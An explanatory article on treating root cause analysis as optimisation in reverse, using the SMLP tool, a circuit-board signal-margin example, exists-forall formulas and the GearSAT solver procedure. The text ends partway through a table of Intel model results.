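# Root cause analysis as the inverse of optimisation: searching for regions where a system fails

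## What does it mean to look for causes of failure by reversing an optimiser?

Root cause analysis traces a failure back to conditions that someone can change. Optimisation searches for the settings at which a system performs best. In *SMLP*, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) proposed treating root cause analysis as optimisation in reverse, although engineers mostly treat the two as separate jobs. Software that can find settings with a good response can also find settings with a bad one if someone swaps the definitions of good and bad. SMLP (Symbolic Machine Learning Prover) is an open-source tool they developed at the University of Manchester and at Intel, where engineers use it to choose configurations for analog hardware. A reversed search uses an optimiser's machinery to find unacceptable responses instead of good ones. People in data mining, control engineering, reliability analysis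 and machine learning run similar searches under other names.

### One circuit board, two questions

One example is a printed circuit board that carries data from one chip to another. The signal leaves the first chip through its package (the housing that connects the chip to the board), runs along a copper trace and enters the second chip through another package. The signal weakens on the way, and some of it reflects back wherever the path changes. Engineers can grade the whole link with one number, the channel operating margin (COM), which measures in decibels how far the signal stands above noise and interference.

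Signal Integrity Journal's *Machine Learning Applications for COM Based Simulation of 112Gbs Systems* describes such a case, which Manukovsky, Shlepnev, Khasidashvili and Zalianski presented at the DesignCon conference in 2020. They simulated links running at 112 gigabits per second and varied the path length inside the package, the length and impedance of the board trace (impedance is how strongly it opposes a changing current), the thickness and electrical properties of the insulating layer, the roughness of the copper and the spacing between paired traces. A link failed if it was below 3 dB, and they counted it as excellent at 4 dB.

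Temperature is not among their variables, but it should be included because the share of the signal lost in copper and insulation changes when they are warm. With temperature added, the forward question is which lengths, impedance and materials give the highest COM at the temperatures the board will operate at. The reversed question is which combinations of those choices and temperatures push COM below 3 dB.

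Manukovsky and colleagues asked the reversed question about their own list of variables, looking for the ranges of values that best accounted for the failures. The most important single variable was the length of the path inside the package, although engineers commonly expect it to be the length of the trace on the board. The most important combination of three variables was package length, board length and impedance. Over trace lengths from half an inch to 12 inches, links that were too short or too long failed, while those in the middle did much better. A long trace weakens the signal, and the usual explanation for the failures at the short end is that a short trace leaves the reflections too strong. Manukovsky and colleagues concede that a specialist could have explained all this without the software, but the software found these patterns from the simulated data alone.

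### The vocabulary

The lengths, the impedance and the choice of insulation are *knobs*, parameters that the designer fixes before anybody uses the system. Temperature is an *input*, a quantity that the environment sets during use. The *response* is the measured output for one choice of knobs and inputs, here COM. With p for the knobs, x for the inputs and y for the response, the board is a function y = f(p, x).

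Whether a variable is a knob depends partly on the task. Brauße and colleagues point out that every variable is a knob in the usual kind of optimisation. In ordinary verification, where an engineer checks that a finished design meets a requirement, all the variables are inputs. The board has both knobs and inputs.

An *objective* is the quantity that an optimiser tries to maximise or minimise. It may be the response itself or something computed from it, such as COM less a penalty for expensive insulation. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold. Some constraints limit the settings, such as a trace of at most 12 inches and a temperature between 0 and 70 °C. Others set a requirement for the response, such as a COM of at least 3 dB. Limits on the settings matter just as much when searching for failures, because finding that a board fails at 400 °C is of little use if it will never run that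 hot.

The *margin* says how far a response is from violating the requirement, and it turns negative once the response does so. For the board it is y − 3, so a COM of 3.4 dB leaves a margin of 0.4 and a COM of 2.5 dB a margin of −0.5. (Channel operating margin is unluckily named for this purpose. It is the response, and the margin is what remains of it after subtracting the 3 dB.)

Simulating or building every board would take too long, so engineers often fit a function, called a *model*, to samples of the system and search that instead. SMLP can fit neural networks, polynomials and models made of decision trees. Because no fit is perfect, a failure found on the model still needs a test on the board.

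A *counterexample* is a single point that violates a stated requirement, such as a particular package with a particular trace at 60 °C and 2.5 dB. A *failure region* is a set of neighbouring points where the response is unacceptable, either everywhere or with a stated frequency. For example, if every board with a trace under 1.5 inches failed at every temperature above 40 °C, those conditions would define a failure region.

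### The proposal, and why it asks for regions

SMLP's optimiser looks for a setting that performs well even when it is varied slightly, rather than for the single best point. *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*, an earlier paper on the method by Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, scores each candidate setting by the worst response anywhere in a small neighbourhood around it, then looks for the candidate with the best score. A factory never hits a specified length or thickness exactly, and operating conditions drift, so an excellent setting next to a steep drop in performance is useless. The optimiser therefore spends much of its time searching for bad points near promising candidates, and it discards any candidate that has one nearby.

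Brauße and colleagues start from there in their 2024 proposal. They reason that if optimisation with stability means finding regions where the response is good or excellent, then root-causing means finding regions where it is unacceptable. They write that the same tool can do both "simply by swapping the definition of excellent vs unacceptable", though the logical formula behind the tool has to change accordingly. The two words are not exact opposites on the board's scale, since a link at 3.5 dB is neither excellent nor unacceptable.

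Why not collect counterexamples and stop there? Their answer is that counterexamples are separate points, and an engineer looking at a handful of them cannot readily tell which values of which variables were critical. A made-up case shows the difficulty. Suppose that three boards have failed:

| Board | Package path | Trace length | Impedance | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 mm | 1 inch | 92 ohms | 65 °C |
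| B | 12 mm | 2 inches | 101 ohms | 30 °C |
| C | 12 mm | 1 inch | 88 ohms | 50 °C |

The package path is the same in all three, perhaps because nobody tested any other, and the traces are all short. Either fact might matter, or the two together, or neither. More failures of the same sort would not settle it, because they give no information about the boards nearby. Suppose instead that nine in ten boards fail when the package path is 12 mm and the trace is no longer than 2 inches, compared with one in ten elsewhere, and that impedance and temperature make no difference within that group. An engineer can act on this, because it gives the ranges of two variables to investigate and two others to ignore within those ranges.

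SMLP has two ways to find regions of failure. One is subgroup discovery, a data-mining method that searches recorded results for ranges of a few variables in which failures are unusually frequent. The other searches the model for a *stable witness* to failure, a point whose whole surrounding neighbourhood fails. Only subgroup discovery fully answers the paper's own objection to counterexamples, because it gives the engineer the short list of variables that was missing. A stable witness shows that the failure is not isolated to one point in the model, but its neighbourhood spans every knob at once and has a size the user chose beforehand. To find out which knobs matter, the user would have to do more, for example stretch the neighbourhood along one knob at a time and see when boards begin to pass.

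The proposal takes up two paragraphs in a longer description of the tool, and no root-causing experiment accompanies it. Brauße and colleagues repeat it almost word for word in the user manual of May 2024, with a sample command that looks for subgroups in a toy data set. The industrial results they cite for SMLP's solver come from using it in the forward direction, to choose safe and stable configurations for transmitters and receivers at Intel, typically with 5 to 20 variables. Evidence that reversed searches are useful in practice has to come from other work, and the circuit-board study is one modest example.

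### What root cause analysis ordinarily means

Most people who do root cause analysis for a living would recognise only part of their job in this. The closest thing to an agreed definition is in the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard, *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015). Under the standard, an analysis starts with a *focus event*, which is something that has happened and that somebody wants to explain. A root cause is a causal factor "with no predecessor that is relevant for the purpose of the analysis", and an event normally has more than one.

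The phrase about purpose matters because chains of causes have no natural end. In a stock example, a machine stops because a fuse has blown. The fuse blew because a bearing ran dry and overloaded the machine. The bearing ran dry because the oil pump was weak, and the pump was weak because metal scrap had got in and worn its shaft. An investigator who stops at the fuse will replace it, but it will soon blow again. One who traces the failure to the scrap will fit a filter, and one with a wider brief may ask why nobody had inspected the pump for a year. IEC asks investigators to give an explicit reason for where they stop, which it calls the stopping rule.

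The IEC standard sets out five steps: initiation, establishing the facts, analysis, validation and presentation of the results. A reversed search could help with analysis, and perhaps with establishing the facts. It has no obvious place in deciding whether to investigate or in interviewing the people who were there. The standard mentions data mining in an annex of useful tools, separately from its main techniques, such as fault trees and fishbone diagrams.

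Root cause analysis in the IEC's sense covers only events that have occurred, although the standard says that engineers can adapt some of its techniques for use during design. The Mission Assurance Improvement Workshop's *Root Cause Investigation Best Practices Guide*, which a team of practitioners compiled in 2014, likewise starts from a confirmed significant anomaly. A reversed search needs no event, so it can return a region in which nobody has yet built a board, which is much of its appeal to designers.

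The other difference is what can count as a cause. IEC counts organisational characteristics and human behaviour as causes, along with design and outside events. A reversed search can return only ranges of the variables included in the function. If boards fail because a supplier made an unannounced change to its insulation, and no variable records the supplier, the search will at best find something that correlates with the change. It is a separate question whether a failure region is a cause of anything.

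Chip companies use the term more loosely, which probably explains why the name seemed natural in the work on SMLP. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (Khasidashvili, 2022) observes that "root-causing" means different things to different engineers working on the same bug. For the engineer responsible for module A, it may mean collecting enough evidence that the bug is not in module A, then calling a colleague. For the colleague, it means confirming that the bug comes from module B's own code or circuitry. Once the chip is in silicon, it may mean tracing the failure to a physical device that is weak under some combination of temperature, voltage or power. In that last case, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The answer is a device and a set of conditions, and a failure region describes such a set.

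### Three ideas with similar names

*Inverse optimisation* is a different problem, despite the similar name. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define it as taking decisions as given and finding an objective, or constraints, that would make them optimal or nearly so. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), an observer knows what an agent is allowed to do but not what she wants, watches how she acts in a series of situations, and infers an objective that also predicts her later choices. For the circuit board, this would mean studying the boards a manufacturer has sold, assuming each was the best by the manufacturer's own criteria, and estimating how many cents a decibel is worth to the manufacturer. A reversed search starts with the 3 dB requirement and looks for where boards violate it.

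*Inverting a function* means starting from a desired output and finding the setting that produces it, such as the trace length that gives exactly 3.7 dB. *Machine learning surrogate modeling methods in inverse high-speed link design* (Wang, 2022) is an example from the same field. Reversing an optimiser is more closely related to this, since the set of all failing boards is the preimage of the values below 3 dB. But a function has a true inverse only if each output comes from a single setting, and on this board very short and very long traces both give poor values. A reversed search doesn't need that condition, because it looks for a region that lies entirely or mostly inside the failing set and doesn't have to match each decibel value to the board that produced it.

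*Duality in linear programming* is the likeliest source of confusion, because the SMLP authors call root cause analysis "dual" to optimisation. In linear programming the word has an exact meaning. To every problem of the form

maximise cᵀz subject to Az ≤ b and z ≥ 0

there belongs a partner built from the same numbers,

minimise bᵀu subject to Aᵀu ≥ c and u ≥ 0,

and a theorem ties the two together. Any permitted u gives a ceiling on what the first problem can reach, and if either problem has an optimum then so does the other, with the same value. For a very small case, maximise 3z subject to 2z ≤ 8. The best z is 4, which gives 12. The partner is to minimise 8u subject to 2u ≥ 3. The best u is 1.5, which gives 12 again. Somebody who has solved the second problem thus holds a proof that nobody can do better than 12 in the first.

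Brauße and colleagues use "dual" to mean that good and bad trade places. They prove no duality theorem, and the idea does not depend on one. Minimising f is the same computation as maximising −f, so a program that can do one can do the other. An engineer who knows that the best setting reaches 5 dB still has to run a second search to find out whether the worst one is at 4 dB or −2 dB.

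## What exactly changes when good and bad are swapped?

SMLP's optimiser looks for one knob setting that stays good at every nearby setting and for every input. An engineer who reverses it to search for failures has to decide whether to change "one" and "every" as well as "good". Swapping only "good" for "bad" will find boards that fail at all temperatures, but may miss every board that fails only on a hot day.

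### The formula behind the forward search

Brauße and colleagues express SMLP's searches in a single formula. In words, there is a legal knob setting such that, for every setting near it and every input, the response meets the condition. In symbols, simplified a little:

∃p [ legal(p) ∧ ∀p′ ∀x ( near(p, p′) ∧ allowed(x) ⟹ good(f(p′, x)) ) ]

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "if … then". For the circuit board, p is the setting on the drawing, including package path and trace length, and p′ is the setting of a board the factory might produce instead. The condition near(p, p′) is true when p′ lies in the *stability region* of p, usually a box or ball of fixed radius around it. The input x is the temperature, f is the model, and good(y) is the condition on the response, such as a COM of at least 3 dB.

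Because ∃p comes before ∀x, the designer has to choose one board before she knows the temperature. If ∀x came first, she could choose a different board for each temperature, which is much easier but doesn't help anyone who sells boards.

Logicians call this an exists-forall formula, and plain optimisation can take the same form. In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) write minimisation as the search for an x such that f(x) is no greater than f(x′) for every other x′. Their "for every" covers all other points in the domain, whereas SMLP's covers only the inputs and the points close to p.

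To get from a yes-or-no formula to an optimiser, replace good(y) with "y is at least T" and raise T until the formula stops being true. Provided that f reaches its highest and lowest values, the largest T that works is

max over p of [ min over p′ near p, and over x, of f(p′, x) ].

The inner minimum is a board's lowest COM over all its near-copies and temperatures, and the outer maximum picks the board with the highest such minimum. A board that reaches 5 dB as drawn but has a near-copy at 2.8 dB therefore ranks below one that stays between 3.4 and 3.6 dB.

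Other fields also use this max-min objective. In *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018) applied it to functions that take a lot of resources to sample, and describe it as favouring broad peaks over narrow ones. They also show that a standard optimiser, which aims for the highest point, can settle on a narrow peak and score badly on this objective. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) justifies the objective for biological manufacturing on the grounds that production plants rarely run a process at exactly the recommended settings.

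### Three ways to reverse it

The simplest reversal replaces good(y) with bad(y) and leaves everything else alone:

∃p [ legal(p) ∧ ∀p′ ∀x ( near(p, p′) ∧ allowed(x) ⟹ bad(f(p′, x)) ) ]

This is a search for a region that fails at every input. A program that maximises f can run the search on −f without further changes. This search is the closest match to the proposal by Brauße and colleagues, whose definition of a stable witness requires the condition to hold for all inputs. The search is also very demanding, because a board qualifies only if all its near-copies fail at every temperature from 0 °C to 70 °C. A single test at any of these temperatures would expose such a board, so designers seldom need a search to find it.

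What an engineer usually has in mind is a region that *fails at one input*, such as boards that all fail at 65 °C. For that, x has to move from the "for every" part of the formula to the "there is" part:

∃p ∃x [ legal(p) ∧ allowed(x) ∧ ∀p′ ( near(p, p′) ⟹ bad(f(p′, x)) ) ]

SMLP's query mode treats inputs this way. The user describes a condition, and the solver can choose the input as well as the knobs. The same input must then produce the failure in every near-copy. Letting each near-copy fail at its own temperature would be a weaker requirement. One drawback is that the region has width in the knobs but not in the temperature, so it could consist of failures at exactly 65 °C that disappear at 65.1 °C. An engineer who wants width in the temperature can give it a radius too, as though it were another knob.

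The remaining possibility is to put "not" in front of the whole forward formula. *Not* turns each "there is" into "for every" and each "and" into "or", and the other way about. It also turns a strict inequality into a non-strict one pointing the other way, so that the opposite of "above 0" is "0 or below". *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020) sets out these rules for formulas over real numbers. Applied to SMLP's formula, they give

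∀p [ legal(p) ⟹ ∃p′ ∃x ( near(p, p′) ∧ allowed(x) ∧ bad(f(p′, x)) ) ]

In words, every legal setting has a near-copy that fails at some input, so no setting is safe. SMLP can establish this without a reversed search, because its solver can determine that a forward search has no solution. Finding the optimum is also enough, since if the best COM that any board can guarantee is 2.6 dB, no board can guarantee 3 dB.

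These results do not all imply one another. A region that fails at every input also fails at one input, as long as the environment allows at least one. But neither kind of region rules out a safe board somewhere else, and the absence of safe boards does not imply that there is a failure region. Suppose that boards fail only in thin stripes, one at every half inch of trace length, and that "near" means within half an inch. Then every stability region is an inch wide and contains a stripe, so no setting is safe. Yet no stability region fails throughout, so a search for a failure region will correctly find nothing.

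### A system with one knob and one input

A toy system, small enough to work by hand, makes the three reversals easier to compare. It has one knob p between −2 and 2, one input x between −1 and 1, and this response:

- y = x, if x is above 0
- y = p, if x is 0 or below and p is above 0
- y = 0, if x is 0 or below and p is 0 or below

Suppose that any response above 0 is unacceptable, and that the stability region extends 0.5 on either side of p.

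The settings that fail at every input are those with p above 0.5. When x is positive, the response is x, which is above 0, so the system fails whatever the knob's value. When x is 0 or negative, the response is above 0 only if the knob is. Every near-copy of p must therefore be above 0, and the lowest is p − 0.5. The value p = 0.5 is excluded because one of its near-copies is p′ = 0, where the response to a negative input is 0.

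Failing at one input is far easier. When x = 0.3, the response is 0.3 at every knob setting p, so every p from −2 to 2 is the centre of a failure region. The solver might return p = −1.7 with x = 0.3, but an engineer would be wrong to blame that setting, because the knob makes no difference at that input.

It follows that no setting is safe, since x = 0.3 spoils them all.

Small changes to the ranges can make some of the three results hold without the others. If the knob can only go from −2 to 0, no setting fails at every input, because a negative input now gives 0 at every setting. All the settings still fail at x = 0.3, so none is safe. If instead the knob keeps its full range but the input can never be positive, the response is p when p is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Settings above 0.5 still fail at every input, but those at −0.5 or below are now safe. In this last case, an engineer can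 move the knob to a safe setting. With the original ranges or the restricted knob, no setting will help, and she has to protect the system from positive inputs or relax the requirement.

### The worst point and the worst region

Each of these yes-or-no questions has a numerical version, and these versions differ in the order of "max" and "min". The margin, m(p, x), is negative when the response is unacceptable. In the example, m = −y.

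| Question | Quantity to compute | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does any single point fail? | min over p and x of m(p, x) | −2 |
| Does some region fail at one input? | min over p and x of [ max over p′ near p of m(p′, x) ] | −1.5 |
| Does some region fail at every input? | min over p of [ max over p′ near p, and over x, of m(p′, x) ] | 0, a limit |
| Is no setting safe? | max over p of [ min over p′ near p, and over x, of m(p′, x) ] | −1 |

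A negative value normally means yes. The worst single point is p = 2 with a negative input, where the response is 2. That point is also the centre of the worst region at one input, but the region scores only −1.5 because the mildest near-copy, at p′ = 1.5, now sets the score. The −1 in the last row is the best guarantee any setting can offer, because an input of 1 always produces a response of 1.

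The value is 0 for settings above 0.5, even though the formula has shown that they fail at every input, because the margin of failure can be arbitrarily small. At p = 1, an input of 0.001 gives a response of 0.001, and smaller inputs bring the margin closer to 0 without reaching it. The numerical version therefore gives the same value for this setting as for p = −1, where a negative input gives a margin of exactly 0 and no failure.

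This matters for solvers that work to a tolerance. Kong and colleagues define one kind that may accept a solution to a slightly loosened formula, and they observe that the difference between "above" and "at least" then stops mattering. Loosened by a small amount δ, "y is above 0" becomes "y is at least −δ", which is true throughout the example. Such a solver could legitimately return p = −1 as a setting that fails at every input, although half the inputs cause no failure there. Searching for violations larger than the tolerance is safer. If "unacceptable" means above 0.1, an input of 0.05 gives an acceptable response at every setting, so no setting fails at every input any more, though the failures at x = 0.3 remain.

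An engineer looking for the worst point could end up with a quite different circuit board from one looking for the worst region. Suppose COM drops to −2 dB in a pit a tenth of an inch wide, and stays near 2.5 dB across two inches of short traces. The plain minimum is in the pit. But if the stability region extends a quarter of an inch each way, every region around the pit also contains boards at 3.4 dB, which pass. The min-max search therefore returns the short traces, where a whole region fails. Bogunovic and colleagues describe the same preference for broad peaks, applied here to broad valleys.

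There is also a proven lower limit on how many samples any method needs in the forward direction. The proof uses functions with narrow valleys, which take many samples to find and make any nearby setting unsuitable. A forward search therefore has to detect every narrow valley close to the setting it recommends. A reversed search for regions can ignore narrow valleys, but it has to detect narrow ridges, where a few good boards interrupt a stretch of bad ones.

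A larger stability radius makes a forward search reject more settings, so those that remain are safer, but it makes a reversed search find fewer failures. In the example, increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1.5 shrinks the set of settings that fail at every input from those above 0.5 to those above 1.5, although the system has not improved. Requiring a condition to hold for every input has the same effect. An engineer who chose a large radius for safety in her optimiser and reuses it to search for failures will make that search less sensitive.

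She could also let the search determine the radius. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) fixes the response that counts as good enough and looks for the setting that stays good enough under the largest disturbance. The reverse is a search for the widest region that fails. In the example, if she keeps "every input", the failing settings run from just above 0 to 2, so the widest region is centred near p = 1 and extends almost 1 in each direction.

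### What stays, and what lies in between

Swapping good and bad should reverse only the condition on the response. The legal knob settings, the allowed inputs, the stability region and the model all describe the system, so they stay the same whether somebody is looking for good boards or bad ones.

It is easy to reverse the limits on the settings by mistake. Suppose an engineer writes the whole specification as one condition, "the trace is at most 12 inches and COM is at least 3 dB". The opposite is "the trace is over 12 inches or COM is below 3 dB", which a 13-inch board satisfies however well it works. The search will then return boards she already knew were illegal. She can avoid this by keeping limits on the settings in their own part of the formula, before the "if … then", and reversing only what comes after it.

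If she mistypes the temperature range as at least 70 °C and at most 0 °C, the limits contradict each other and no temperature is allowed. Any claim about "every input" is then true because there are no inputs to check, so the same board counts as both good and bad at every input. Running both searches is an easy way to catch the mistake, since no setting can be a solution to both when the limits are consistent.

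The objective may also need more than a sign change. If the optimiser was maximising COM minus a penalty for expensive insulation, flipping the sign rewards both low COM and expensive insulation. The search may then return an expensive board that works perfectly. To find failures, the user should remove the penalty and minimise COM alone.

Brauße and colleagues' proposal equates "not good" with "unacceptable", which is correct only if a single threshold separates the two. The circuit-board study had separate thresholds for excellent and failing links, so a link can fall between them. Negating "excellent" in that study gives "below 4 dB", and a region found with that condition might consist entirely of acceptable boards at 3.5 dB. To search for failures, the engineer has to change the threshold as well as reverse the inequality.

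Even with one threshold, the stability region leaves a middle band of settings that neither search returns, because they have both good and bad settings close by. In the version of the example where the input is never positive, settings at −0.5 or below are safe and settings above 0.5 fail throughout, so the band is 1 wide, twice the radius. A designer should therefore not necessarily accept a setting just because a search for failures leaves it out.

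### Several requirements at once

Real specifications usually contain several requirements. Suppose the board must have a COM of at least 3 dB, draw no more than 5 watts and delay the signal by no more than 2 nanoseconds. A good board meets all three, so a bad board misses the first *or* the second *or* the third. Since it can miss more than one, there are seven combinations of failure.

In a forward search, a program can check the three requirements separately because "for every" distributes over "and". Every near-copy meets all three requirements exactly when every near-copy meets the COM requirement, every near-copy meets the power requirement and every near-copy meets the delay requirement. Kong and colleagues use this rule to put their formulas into a standard form.

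In the reversed search, a region qualifies if every board in it fails at least one requirement, but the boards need not all fail the same one. For example, a stability region qualifies if its shorter boards have too little COM and its longer ones have too much delay. An engineer who repaired the COM problem would fix only the shorter boards.

She can avoid such mixtures by running a separate search for each requirement. Each region she finds then has one kind of failure throughout, which makes it much easier to investigate. But separate searches will miss the mixed region, even though it contains no working board. A sensible compromise is to run the separate searches first and then the combined one, and to treat any region that only the combined search finds as more than one problem.

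### Why one direction can be much harder

Changing f to −f is trivial, but the shape of −f may make it much harder to minimise. A function is *convex* if it is shaped like a bowl, so that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀², with each variable between −1 and 1, is a convex function on a 20-dimensional cube. Its minimum is at the centre, where every variable is 0. A program can find this minimum from any starting point by going downhill, because there are no other low points to get stuck in.

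To maximise the same function, a program has to go to a corner, where every variable is −1 or 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, all with the worst possible value of 20. The sum of squares is an easy case because the corners tie, so any one will do. If the function also contains terms that link the variables, the corners can have different values, and going uphill may end at a corner that is higher than its neighbours but well below the highest. A computer can still check a million corners, but with 60 variables there are more than a billion billion.

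A convex function on a region with flat sides always has a maximum at a corner, but finding that corner can be hard. Han, Li and Li (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization*, cite a proof by Pardalos and Vavasis that the problem is NP-hard even for a quadratic function of rank two, which depends on only two weighted sums of the variables. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows moderately with its size. Han and colleagues also report that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee in general to get within a fixed factor of the maximum. By contrast, *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) describes convex minimisation as much easier than the general problem, in theory and in practice.

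One exception is a response that depends on a single weighted sum, since a program only has to find the lowest and highest values of that sum and evaluate the function at both. Han and colleagues extend this to higher ranks, where the rank is the number of weighted sums the response depends on, for domains with certain kinds of symmetry. Under some further conditions, the number of cases to check grows roughly as n²ʳ for n variables and rank r. That number is manageable at rank two but far too large to check for the sum of squares, whose rank is 20.

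Whether it is harder to search for good boards or bad ones depends on the shape of the response. A forward search maximises COM, so it is easier when the response is *concave*, a hump instead of a bowl. Boards that fail when the trace is too short or too long, but work in between, are consistent with this shape. With a single hump, the good lengths form one stretch and the bad ones form two, one at each end. Going uphill leads to the good stretch from any starting point, but going downhill leads to only one of the bad ends, and a program that stops there will miss the other. If the response were a bowl, the search for good boards would have to compare the ends instead.

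Searching for regions complicates this further because it involves two problems, choosing where to put the stability region and checking everything inside it. Suppose the response is a single hump in all its variables. When the search is for good regions, choosing is easy because the worst response in a region of fixed size also forms a single hump as the region moves. Checking is hard because the lowest point of a box under the hump is at one of its corners. When the search is for failures, checking is easy because a program only has to climb to the highest point in the box and see whether it is still a failure, but choosing where to look is hard.

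Neural networks and models made of decision trees, which SMLP can also fit, are generally neither convex nor concave, so a solver for them has to handle non-convex problems whether it is searching for the best or the worst outcomes. Reversing the search makes the most difference when an optimiser is fast because it relies on convexity. Changing the sign is easy, but the optimiser may then report the nearest bad corner as the worst one.

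## How does an exact solver find a region where everything fails?

An *exact solver* either finds a point that satisfies a formula or proves that none exists, up to a stated tolerance, so it isn't limited to the nearest bad region. SMLP uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic on real numbers.

Even these solvers have trouble when a formula has a "for every" inside a "there is". Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) published such a formula for one of Intel's devices and noted that two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not solve formulas of that kind. *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks* (2020) introduced their procedure for getting around this, GearSAT. It replaces the hard question with a series of easier ones, each only about whether some point exists.

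### The procedure, reversed

With failure as the target, GearSAT repeats three steps:

1. Find a legal setting that fails and that no earlier round has excluded. If there is none, stop and report that there is no failure region.
2. Look for an acceptable setting inside the candidate's stability region. If there is none, stop and report the region as certified.
3. Otherwise, exclude every setting whose own stability region would contain that acceptable setting, and go back to step 1.

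The third step saves most of the work. If a candidate has an acceptable near-copy, the procedure can discard that candidate and every other setting with the same near-copy together.

With positive inputs ruled out, the earlier toy system has the response max(0, p), where the knob p lies between −2 and 2. Suppose that a response of 0.1 or more is a failure and that the stability region extends 0.5 on either side of p. The solver might first propose p = 0.2, which fails with a response of 0.2. Its stability region runs from −0.3 to 0.7, but the response at −0.3 is 0, which is acceptable. The procedure therefore excludes every p within 0.5 of −0.3, from −0.8 to 0.2. If the solver then proposes p = 1, the region runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The mildest response there is 0.5, so every setting in the region fails, and the procedure certifies the region and stops.

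It is easy to check by hand that any p from 0.6 upwards would have worked. How quickly the procedure finds one depends on which acceptable setting the solver happens to return. If it had returned 0.09 instead of −0.3, the procedure would have excluded the range from −0.41 to 0.59, and nearly every remaining failing setting would have been the centre of a failure region.

The exclusions should apply only in step 1. The text of Brauße and colleagues' 2022 paper on constraint solving and Bayesian techniques describes the method this way, but the printed pseudocode also applies them in step 2. Following the pseudocode literally can give a wrong answer in this example. After the first round, the solver could propose p = 0.3, whose stability region starts at −0.2. All the acceptable settings in that region lie in the excluded area, so step 2 would skip them and wrongly certify that the whole region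 fails.

The same loop handles inputs, but how much each round excludes depends on the kind of failure region. If a region has to fail at every input, step 2 can choose any temperature, so one board that works at one temperature rules out all the boards near it. If the region only has to fail at one input, step 1 chooses the temperature and step 2 has to keep it. A board that works at 65 °C then rules out its neighbours only at 65 °C, and the solver can propose them again at 65.1 °C. Giving the temperature its own radius makes each round exclude a range of temperatures, which shortens the search.

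### What the tolerances promise

Without a tolerance, the loop might never end. Suppose the solver always returns the acceptable setting at the far left of the stability region. Refuting 0.2 then excludes settings only up to exactly 0.2, so the next candidates could be 0.21, 0.215, 0.2175 and so on, never reaching 0.22. Kong and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods that alternate between proposing and refuting. Such a method must finish on a finite list of options because it never tries the same option twice, but with real numbers it can keep finding new options that barely differ from the ones it has tried.

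GearSAT prevents this by widening every exclusion by a small distance δ. With δ = 0.01, refuting 0.2 excludes everything up to 0.21. Each refutation excludes at least the settings within 0.01 of the candidate, so candidates are always more than 0.01 apart. In the example, the failing settings run from 0.1 to 2, which leaves room for at most 190 candidates. This maximum rises steeply with more variables. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, it is 100 to the power of the number of variables, or 10 billion for five variables and 10⁴⁰ for twenty. Real searches need far fewer rounds, but the guarantee that the procedure will stop doesn't ensure that it will stop within a practical time.

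The widening can also make the procedure miss a failure region that only just fits. Suppose the system failed from 0.1 to 1.105 and nowhere else. A region of radius 0.5 fits into that stretch if its centre is between 0.6 and 0.605, but a region of radius 0.51 does not fit. An acceptable setting at 0.0999 would exclude all centres up to 0.6099, including all those that work, and the procedure would report no failure region.

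Brauße and colleagues state that their full algorithm is "sound, δ-complete and terminating". *Sound* means that every point in a region it certifies fails in the model. *Terminating* means that it always stops. *δ-complete* means that if it answers "none", no region would still fail throughout after its radius grew by δ. There may still be a region that fails throughout at its original size.

δ has a different meaning in the paper that introduced the term, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). The paper loosens the inequalities, as Kong and colleagues later did, instead of widening the neighbourhoods. With this approach, a "no" is exact and a "yes" is approximate, the opposite of GearSAT. If the formula includes the sine function, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case. The relaxed problem, with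 every variable bounded, is decidable and NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Gao and colleagues argue that the approximate "yes" is acceptable in practice because a system that would become unsafe after a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe.

When the user wants a number and not just a yes or no, the optimiser uses a different tolerance, ε. GearSAT tests one threshold at a time, so the optimiser runs it repeatedly, halving the gap between a threshold it has reached and one it has shown to be out of reach, until the gap is smaller than ε. In the example, the worst region is again the one at p = 2, with a mildest response of 1.5. Starting from 0.1 and 2 with ε = 0.05, the optimiser would reach 1.05, fail to reach 1.525, then reach 1.2875, 1.40625, 1.465625 and 1.4953. It would conclude that the mildest response lies between 1.4953 and 1.525.

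The tolerances ε and δ can interfere. At the threshold of 1.4953, only settings within a few thousandths of p = 2 work. If the solver tries 1.96 first and refutes it with 1.495, the widened exclusion reaches 2.005 and so covers p = 2. The optimiser would then put the value below 1.4953, which is wrong, though only by 0.005. An engineer who needs the result to be accurate to within ε should choose a much smaller δ.

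### What happened on Intel's models

The 2022 paper tested whether a faster but less reliable method could do some of the searching. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the values sampled so far and uses it to choose the next sample. It often finds high or low points quickly, but it cannot prove that they are the highest or lowest. Brauße and colleagues used it to search for candidates, for counterexamples or for both, and ran the exact solver (Z3) whenever it found nothing, so every certificate still depends on the exact solver.

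The tests used six neural-network models of signal quality in transmitters and receivers at Intel, with ε = 0.05 and a time limit of two days. These were forward searches for settings that stay good, so a candidate was a good setting and a counterexample was a bad one nearby. The table gives the response that each version could guarantee throughout some stability region. It lists a time only where the search finished, which required proving that no other region could beat the result by 0.05 or more.

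| Model | Exact solver alone | Bayesian search for counterexamples | Bayesian search for candidates | Bayesian search for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 (2 h 19 min) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
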